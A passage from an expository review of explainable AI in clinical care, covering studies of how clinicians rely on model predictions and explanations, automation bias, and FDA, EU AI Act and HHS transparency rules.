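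The opposing view is that follow-up questions only produce more plausible text. The second answer comes from the same process as the first, so it is no better evidence of what caused the first. It may also be persuasive for the wrong reasons. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care, told JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, that overall rankings by physicians would favour the leading general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. If a doctor asks whether the diagnosis might be heart failure, her question may also steer the model towards that answer, just as far cruder hints steered the models in Afolabi and colleagues' study.

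Each view is right about a different question. If the doctor asks for the passage that supports a dose, she gets a source outside the model that she can read and judge for herself. But she has no way to check the model's reply when she asks why it recommended the dose.

A doctor can also ask the model what would change its advice, and she can partly check the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats identifying such changes as a separate ability from explaining the current answer, since a model might be good at one and poor at the other. If the answer is that a normal creatinine would change the advice, the doctor can test this by entering one in a new conversation. She should repeat the test several times, because the models in Bolla and colleagues' study gave the same answer in only 73 to 96% of repeated runs. She also has to know which value is worth changing, which is hardest to judge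 outside her own field.

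## Do explanations and readable models improve clinical decisions?

A doctor can read a faithful explanation of a model's output and still make the same mistake they would have made without it. To test whether explanations help, researchers give clinicians cases and a model's output, with or without an explanation, and compare their answers. In several experiments since 2023, clinicians were more accurate with a model's prediction than without one, but the explanation added little. Other experiments had different results, partly because they measured different things.

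### Trust, understanding, accuracy and reliance

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions researchers have used. Some are neutral, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" Others are leading, such as asking whether people agree with the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A clinician who trusts the system because it is usually right has no good way to respond to that statement.

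Researchers also usually use questionnaires to measure how well people feel they understand a model. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, included the statement "It was transparent to me how the AI came to a diagnosis." People can agree with this and be mistaken, but few studies test their understanding by checking whether they can predict the model's output for a new case.

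Accuracy is the share of cases that clinicians get right after seeing a model's output. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Clinicians overrely on a model when they accept its wrong outputs and underrely on it when they reject correct ones.

How much people say they trust AI advice is a poor guide to whether they follow it. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices often followed wrong AI advice even though they said they were sceptical of it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tries to separate stated trust from behaviour. Physicians compared the written reasoning of two systems and chose the one that was more coherent and closer to their own way of reaching a diagnosis. The study also measured "behavioral trust", defined as the intention to adopt a system's output.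 But intending to use an output is different from using it to make a decision about a patient, and physicians might also choose a wrong answer in the comparison if its reasoning sounded familiar.

### Why a study has to include wrong outputs

Suppose two doctors each check 50 head scans for bleeding, with help from a model that is correct on 40 of them. Doctor A always gives the model's answer, while Doctor B sometimes overrides it.

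| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the model is right (40 scans) | 40 | 34 |
| Correct answers when the model is wrong (10 scans) | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 40 (80%) | 42 (84%) |

Doctor B is more accurate overall. But in a study that used only the 40 correct outputs, Doctor A would score 100% and Doctor B 85%, and any explanation that made doctors follow the outputs more often would look better.

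Researchers also need to know what the doctor would have answered alone, because a doctor can agree with a model without relying on it. *Calibrating Reliance* therefore had more than 300 medical professionals make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, on six kinds of task including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and ignoring good advice was the more common and more damaging error.

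Showing clinicians wrong outputs tests whether they can reject the model's advice. To test whether they take in the explanation, researchers can keep the output and replace the explanation with a bad one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases, where the researchers shuffled the numbers in the explanation so that they were matched to the wrong inputs, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians are as confident and accurate with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the explanations are reassuring them but not helping them judge the output.

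### Biased models and heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) is the benchmark for later work. In this experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

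Clinicians first saw two cases without a model, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy changed from the baseline as follows, in percentage points:

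| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction with heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have exposed the bias by marking parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Clinicians who saw them did about two points better with the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did much better at spotting that the husky and wolf predictions relied on snow, but all of their examples came from one faulty classifier. The hospital clinicians each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with sound ones, and also had to diagnose the patients.

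Biased predictions also lowered accuracy far more (11.3 points) than standard ones raised it (2.9 points). If both effects held in a hospital that showed predictions without explanations, about 80% of the predictions would have to be standard for the gains to offset the losses, since 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. Half of the predictions in the experiment were biased, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate. But clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

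In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that better explanation tools were still needed. Later studies have tried other kinds of explanation, and some have tested whether clinicians do as well without explanations.

### Later trials of added explanations

Clinicians underused an AI model in a brain-scan trial by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 2024, later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*). The 125 participants, 50 of them radiologists, looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

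Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice, and it was associated with high uncertainty. Annotated advice reduced this underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. This improvement combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation. Reading time did not fall significantly.

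Whether underreliance (rejecting correct advice) or overreliance (accepting wrong advice) caused more errors may depend on how often the model was right. If a model gives 40 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct outputs and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four errors from underreliance and three from overreliance. Underreliance causes more errors here even though the reader is three times as likely to err when the model is wrong. With a less accurate model, overreliance could easily cause more.

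The difference in tasks may also explain why the annotations helped but Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps did little. A radiologist can often recognise a small bleed once it is pointed out, but a doctor shown a coloured patch over the lungs still has to tell infection from heart failure.

Annotating a scan does not always make clinicians more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the measured gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant.

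*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared two kinds of explanation with information about the model's performance. Its 121 participants were in three groups, which saw either the performance information, a list of how much each input contributed, or similar examples. Each group found 60% to 62% of infected patients, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. People who saw performance information did as well as those who saw explanations, although the title attributes the improvement to explainable AI.

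Predictions alone do not always help either. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, although both came partly from the same image.

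An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 31%. The AI flags the scan too. If its flag were separate evidence that also multiplied the odds by 4, the combined factor would be 16 and the probability would be 64%. But if the AI responded only to the same shadow, its flag adds almost nothing, and she should stay near 31%. An annotation could help by showing her that the AI used the same shadow, but only if it faithfully marks what the model used.

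### When an explanation makes an error more convincing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Lahore, Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, three of its suggestions contained planted errors. This group averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received accurate advice throughout.

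The 11.6-point gap is an average over six cases, and the errors appeared in three of them. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 23 points. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing a result from an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have caught this by comparing the AI's reasons with the record. Because everyone took the course, the trial cannot show whether training made such checks more likely.

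Well-written reasons may prevent some errors and cause others. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a chest imaging study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in August 2026. When a language model gave better reasons, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and expertise protected against this error more than confidence did.

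Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Let p be the share of suggestions that are correct, a the fall in wrongful rejections and b the rise in wrongful acceptances. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the explanation improves decisions when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

If a is 5 percentage points and b is 15, the model has to be right more than 75% of the time. The same explanation could therefore improve decisions at one hospital and worsen them at another where the model is less accurate. The errors are also rarely equally harmful. For example, a missed brain bleed is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

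The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of language-model output. The groups were small, with 23 to 30 people each. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning gave the best results and led to more appropriate reliance, while the familiar list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that a doctor can find a faulty step in an argument but has little to check in a list of plausible answers. The benefit probably comes from reading the steps as an argument, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer.

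The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best and were better at resisting wrong guidance when they saw only the AI's prediction. People relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion, so the findings favour asking users to commit to a diagnosis first. Doing so would also let a hospital record how often the AI changes its doctors' minds.

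Digital Health Insights, apparently reporting on the same research, gives a more favourable result for explanations. Explanations written by a language model did not significantly change physicians' accuracy, but physicians' confidence matched their performance better. This could be valuable because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague. Better-matched confidence differs from appropriate reliance, though, because she can still accept the wrong output despite being unsure.

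Novices have the most to learn from a correct explanation but are also the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations benefited less experienced readers of breast images more, and novices in Gaube and colleagues' trial found annotated advice especially useful.

### Do people catch errors in models they can read?

Rudin's case for readable models depends on people noticing when a calculation they can see goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 non-clinicians. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Every version of the formula gave the same predictions, but only some participants saw its weights, and the display showed either two or eight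 features of each apartment.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, so they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information might have overloaded them. *To explain or not to explain?* cites similar experimental evidence to argue against assuming that clinical tools need explanations.

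Unlike the participants in the apartment experiments, a doctor might know enough medicine to reject an absurd weight, such as the one for asthma in the pneumonia model. But Caruana and colleagues found that weight while examining the model, with time to look for faults. The participants in the apartment experiments were using the model to answer a question, as a doctor on a ward would be. Most of the benefit of readability may therefore come from checking the model before anyone uses it on a patient.

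Evidence from clinicians is more encouraging, though studies rarely test the effect of readability on its own. In a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*, Barnett and colleagues tested a prototype network that classifies recordings of brain activity (EEGs) from intensive care patients and shows similar past recordings. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the network. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with it, a far larger gain than in most of the other experiments. But they never used the network with the past recordings hidden, so an opaque model with the same predictions might have helped as much.

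In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the predictions of a prototype-based model, and finally with its explanations as well. The predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations made the sonographers more confident, which is an improvement only if confidence rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The explanations did not change how much the sonographers trusted or relied on the model, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

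Users also differed in this way in the study of AICare, the interactive tool that Zhu and colleagues built for kidney and pregnancy care. It plots how a patient's risk has changed over successive visits, lists the most influential risk factors, compares the patient with others and adds a recommendation written by a language model. During development, clinicians had rejected a plain risk score because it didn't show how the disease had progressed. The underlying model is a recurrent neural network, so users can read its displays but not the whole calculation.

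Sixteen clinicians worked on cases both with and without AICare, in varying order. They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence with it, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same, so the added confidence is hard to call a benefit. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement or decline in accuracy.

Senior clinicians opened more of the data behind a prediction, looked for reasons to reject it, and took slightly longer over their cases. Junior clinicians interacted with the tool less and used its layout to organise their own analysis. Disagreement with the tool did not necessarily reduce clinicians' trust, and plausible evidence sometimes led them to reconsider. Such a display may teach junior doctors a sensible order for examining a record, but it may also lead them to overlook whatever it omits. Measuring this effect would require cases in which the tool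 had missed something important.

### What makes clinicians trust a model?

Telling clinicians that a model is accurate seems to do surprisingly little for their trust. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 imaginary situations involving clinical AI. The descriptions varied in eight ways, including how accurate the system was, whether the interface was familiar, whether the team agreed about it and whether it explained its output. The estimated effects on trust were:

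| Feature of the situation | Effect on the trust rating |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

The study also reports that signals about process, such as familiarity and explanation, accounted for 80.3% of the total effect, and signals about outcomes accounted for the rest. But there were five process signals and only three outcome signals, so process would have accounted for 62.5% even if every signal had mattered equally. The small effect of accuracy would also be less surprising if the systems described as accurate and inaccurate did not differ much in accuracy.

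The result is still a warning about relying on stated trust, because a hospital could make clinicians trust a poor model more by giving it a familiar screen and an explanation. Clinicians may have good reasons to care about such things, since a team's agreement can reflect months of experience with a tool, while a percentage in a description may come from its vendor. But the experiment measured ratings of imaginary systems, so it cannot show whether those reasons led anyone to a better decision. Professionals' starting levels of trust also varied greatly, and demographics explained only about 6% of the variation, so a hospital could not use age or profession to predict who would trust a tool too much.

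Preferences also differ between doctors and patients. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were. Patients could easily mistake counterfactual explanations for treatment advice, so these need careful wording even if patients like them.

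### Showing how the model did on similar patients

Clinicians may be able to tell when to doubt an AI without knowing how it reached its answer. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

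Suppose the kidney alert showed that the model had been right for 88% of all patients, but for only 11 of the 20 past patients most like this one, who had also just received several litres of fluid. The second figure would give the doctor a reason to distrust the score for this patient in particular, whereas the first applies to everyone. She would have that reason even if she didn't know that fluid dilutes creatinine, which would explain the errors.

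A success rate of 55% among 20 similar past patients could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. A larger group would give a more precise figure but include patients less like the current one. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar. Software that compared age and sex but ignored intravenous fluid would miss the problem, and a clinician who knew how the developers had defined kidney injury could help them avoid this.

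The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn when to rely on an AI more through exposure than through explanation. But the participants may have learned something useful about where the AI fails and not thought of it as understanding when they filled in the questionnaire. A pragmatist such as Nyrup would count it as understanding. The article draws lessons for physicians, although its abstract does not identify the 272 participants as clinicians. Doctors bring their own knowledge to a case, so they might gain less from such a signal or use it better.

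### From test cases to patients

Archived scans and written cases let researchers decide in advance which outputs are wrong, but they change the task. Participants know they are being tested, and their mistakes harm no patient. Yesil points out that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could worsen both overreliance and underreliance in a real emergency department. A written case also leaves out what a doctor learns from talking to a patient, which is often the information a model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that such information improved radiologists' decisions when predictions did not, so an experiment without it may underestimate how well clinicians can correct a model.

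Reliance also changes with experience. Someone who sees six predictions in an afternoon has no time to learn how a model tends to perform, but a nurse who responds to its alerts for a year may learn this well or may stop paying attention. Researchers could find out which happens by following the same clinicians for months, provided they could establish which of the model's outputs had been wrong.

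*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it reviewed. The most rigorous of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who said that Grad-CAM maps were understandable and trustworthy, but this does not show that the maps improved diagnosis.

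None of the experiments described here measured what happened to patients. One obstacle is the number of patients needed. Suppose 10% of patients die when doctors see a prediction alone, and adding an explanation would reduce this to 9.5%. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need more if each doctor treated many of the patients, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes. A hospital could more easily measure doctors' decisions, such as how often they stop a harmful drug after a correct alert or a useful one after a false alert.

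## Can understanding reach clinicians who took no part in development?

Only a tiny share of the people who use a clinical model helped to build it. On the pulmonary hypertension project, one clinician worked out why an early version was too accurate, but a doctor who receives a finished model at another hospital has no such experience. Updates create the same problem at the original hospital. A nurse who had learned how the first version of Epic's sepsis model weighted each input would have known little about the second, which uses trees instead of a regression.

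### What developers can write down

Some of what the builders know fits easily into a document. For the invented kidney model, it might include these points:

| Subject | What the developers can write down | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A case is a rise in creatinine to one and a half times the usual level | How they set the "usual" level for patients with no earlier test |
| Exclusions | The data contain no patients on dialysis | Patients who had only one blood test could never count as cases |
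| Known failures | Scores are too low after several litres of fluid | Failures that nobody has come across yet |
| Reasons for choices | The alert threshold is high because nurses have little time | Alternatives that nobody considered |

The right-hand column is hard to fill in because people rarely record habits that seem obvious to them. Other knowledge is closer to a skill, such as a data scientist's sense that a very good result is a warning sign.

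Even a simple written fact may not reach the user. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) cites a study that instead used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. One sentence about the intended patients would have prevented this if the users had read it and taken it seriously.

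A reader with questions also needs to know whom to ask. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on prediction models, has an item on patient and public involvement. Martens and colleagues point out that papers may therefore leave out others who took part, such as caregivers and community advisers. Papers could also leave out what clinicians contributed, for the same reason.

### Relying on an organisation

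In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue that clinicians need an "institutional explanation", which covers what a model's developers wanted it to do, how clinicians influenced its design, where the developers tested it and how they will keep checking it. They compare accuracy figures and heat maps to a surgical consent form, which patients accept because they already trust the training, certification and oversight of surgeons. The form would do little to reassure someone who lacked that trust.

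This kind of explanation can be useful without describing the model's calculations. One of their examples is a network for detecting melanoma in photographs of skin. If a dermatologist knows that the network relies on appearance, as she does, and that its developers trained it mostly on light-skinned people, she has good reason to be careful when using it for a dark-skinned patient.

An account of a model has to cover the setting where clinicians use it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit images. In real clinics, many images were blurred or off-centre, and the system often could not read them, which made it a burden for the nurses. Even a complete description of the laboratory test would not have prepared them for this.

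Clinicians' understanding of a model also goes out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an Epic model that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, so that justification no longer held. They therefore want developers to tell clinicians when the next audit is due and what remains uncertain.

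They also describe a case in which staff had no such account. A friend of one of the two had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when staff told her that, according to a model, another round would make the cancer less likely to return. The staff pressed her to agree but could not tell her how the developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. This is a single anecdote, but the questions are reasonable, and a short document could have answered all of them.

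Theunissen and Browning are less convincing on the pneumonia model. They doubt that a readable model would have cleared up the doctors' confusion about asthma, since aggressive treatment was not one of its inputs. But the original researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rule about asthma, although people who knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma had to explain it.

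A larger difficulty is that the organisation that explains the model often also sells it. A hospital that relied on Epic's own figures for its first sepsis model would have been misled, so an institutional explanation needs evidence from someone with no financial interest in the sale.

### Giving reasons for technical choices

Developers can provide more detail by recording each important choice and the reason for it, from choosing the problem, through collecting and preparing the data, to training, testing and monitoring the model. The reasons matter because the data alone seldom determine which choice is best. For example, a team may discard poorly scanned records to get cleaner data, and so lose many patients from poorer areas. A list of steps would include only "removed low-quality records", but recording the reason would also show readers that the team had put data quality ahead of coverage,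 which a hospital in a poor area might disagree with.

The same applies to the number of layers in a network, which may come from careful experiments or be the software's default setting. It also applies to the alert threshold, which reflects how many false alarms the developers would accept to avoid missing one case.

A record like this would be long, and a doctor on a ward could not evaluate it. It is better suited to regulators, who have the staff to evaluate it and the authority to demand missing reasons. Doctors would then benefit indirectly, as they do when drug regulators read trial reports. The approach works less well for choices that nobody consciously made, or that several people made together for different reasons.

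### A second hospital with different coding habits

An example shows what either kind of account could achieve. Suppose a kidney model's only input is whether a patient's record contains a diagnosis code for chronic kidney disease, and it alerts for every patient with the code. At the hospital that built it, 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and staff enter the code for all of them. Of these patients, 30% develop acute kidney injury, compared with 5% of the others.

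A second hospital has identical patients, but its staff enter the code for only half of those with chronic disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 100 |
| Alerts followed by kidney injury | 60 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| Injuries without an alert | 40 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The model misses far more injuries at the second hospital, but 30% of its alerts are correct at both hospitals. Doctors at the second hospital could respond to alerts for a year without noticing a problem. The model gives each of the 100 patients with an uncoded disease a risk of 5%, when their true risk is 30%.

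An institutional explanation that included a local audit would help, but only if the audit also followed up patients without alerts. An audit that counted only the share of correct alerts would produce the same 30% and might reassure everyone.

A record of the developers' reasons would help if it included that they used the code because their own staff always enter it. They might not think to write this, since to them it is just how a hospital works. Even if they did, a reader at the second hospital would have to know that staff there often leave the code out. A kidney specialist or someone in the coding department there probably knows this, but the doctor on call may not.

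Some of the missing knowledge is at the hospital adopting the model, so documents from the hospital where it was developed can't supply that knowledge. Similarly, Theunissen and Browning recommend that developers and clinicians work together on site because each group knows things about the model that the other doesn't. The adopting hospital would need to repeat a small part of the development, such as comparing its own codes and labels with those in the training data.

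### What Dutch clinicians wanted to know

Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024 about the information that should come with a clinical model. The participants looked at three descriptions of the same model. The first was a Model Card, a format Google devised mainly for developers. The second was Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians based on the fact boxes used for drugs. The third followed the TRIPOD checklist for academic papers.

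The clinicians liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. But Model Facts lacked information they considered essential, such as how many patients were in the training data and which kinds of patient the developers had left out. One clinician wanted to know whether a model trained only on cancer patients at one stage would suit a patient at the next stage. All the participants saw the three formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

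The clinicians had more trouble with performance figures. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance of sensitivity and specificity was wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what the figures meant but could not "immediately say whether it's good or not". The clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on, which cannot be determined from an AUROC.

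Participants disagreed about warnings. Some AI experts proposed software that refuses to make predictions for patients outside the intended group. One clinician objected that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests and that a doctor should decide. The experts also said they could not write good warnings alone, because developers without clinical training have trouble judging which limitations are critical.

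Mingels, Piehl and colleagues reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026). They found that clinicians emphasised how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, whereas the experts concentrated on technical properties and performance figures. The researchers also criticised their earlier study's assumption that clinicians would use AI safely if they had more and better information.

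The two groups differed, but their concerns overlapped. In the first analysis, clinicians also asked for technical facts about the training data, and experts also stressed that users must know which patients a model is for. The sample was also small, with only eight of the 26 invited clinicians taking part. They all worked in academic or specialist hospitals, and the interviewer had designed the questions for a different purpose.

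The clinicians also largely left trust and accountability to institutions, as Theunissen and Browning would expect. But they reported that these institutions gave them little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

They also learned about systems by experimenting with them, which Mingels and colleagues call tinkering. This gives newcomers some of the builders' experience, and it may replace explanations in time. Rahman (2026) found that explanations were critical for clinicians' initial trust in a tool but mattered less as they became familiar with it. Tinkering can miss problems, though. A doctor at the second hospital could add the missing code to a record and watch the score rise, but she would have no reason to try this unless she suspected that codes were missing.

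### When American software escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

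Networks that read X-rays or mammograms are therefore devices however well anyone explains them. For other software, the last condition turns clinicians' understanding into a legal matter. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, makes four recommendations for meeting it. One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure:

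| What the FDA recommends providing | In the kidney failure example |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Users have the time and training to understand the guidelines behind the list |
| The inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | The software identifies what it takes from the record and sets quality requirements |
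| A plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm | The account also names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them |
| Information about the individual patient, including what is missing or unexpected | The output shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and whether any data are missing |

The FDA recommends that developers describe how an algorithm was developed and validated, even if the software is complex or proprietary. The description should summarise the general method, such as machine learning. It should also give enough detail about the data, for instance sex, ethnicity, disease and place of collection, for clinicians to judge whether those patients resemble their own. Finally, it should report the validation results, including any groups in which the algorithm is untested or performs very unevenly. The FDA advises developers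 to put the most useful information first so that users aren't overloaded.

Another of the agency's examples fails despite a large training dataset. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and other parts of the record, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The labelling gives the purpose, the users and the patients, but clinicians cannot tell which items from the record the software considers, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

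Of the missing items, the list of influential variables is the hardest to supply for an opaque model. A company could add a SHAP chart, but the guidance sets no standard for how faithfully such a list must reflect the model.

The FDA treats urgent decisions differently. It does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time and urgency makes automation bias worse. It therefore counts a sepsis alert as a device. At a public meeting in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff discussed software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if it meets the other conditions, but it does intend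 to enforce them if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, the alert for kidney injury within 48 hours, which gave a doctor ten minutes to decide, would probably count as a device too.

This division of labour is sensible because the agency takes responsibility where clinicians have no time to check for themselves. But the condition about independent review then does nothing for users of urgent alerts, who have the least opportunity to understand them. For slower decisions, the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a company could meet it with documents that few doctors ever open. The non-binding guidance says some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review, and such tests would be more informative than the documents alone.

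### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of high-risk systems whether or not they want an exemption. A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment must be.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough to "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the hospital. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and relevant facts about the training data. The maker can comply by giving this information to the hospital, so doctors depend on what the hospital passes on to them.

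Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate, understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This is closer to a philosopher's idea of understanding, because it describes what a person can do. But a manufacturer cannot ensure that a doctor it has never met has these abilities, so Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

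Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system have a right to ask the deployer to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include emergency triage of patients. Most medical devices are instead classed as high-risk because product safety law already covers them. A patient whom an AI system placed low in an emergency queue could therefore have a right to an explanation, but a patient treated after an ordinary kidney alert would not have one under this article.

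None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The end of model cards in American health records

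In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required makers of certified health record systems to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply. HHS (2023) said this would give clinical users a consistent set of facts for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of the country's hospitals, so the rule reached most clinicians' workplaces, including those far from where a model was built.

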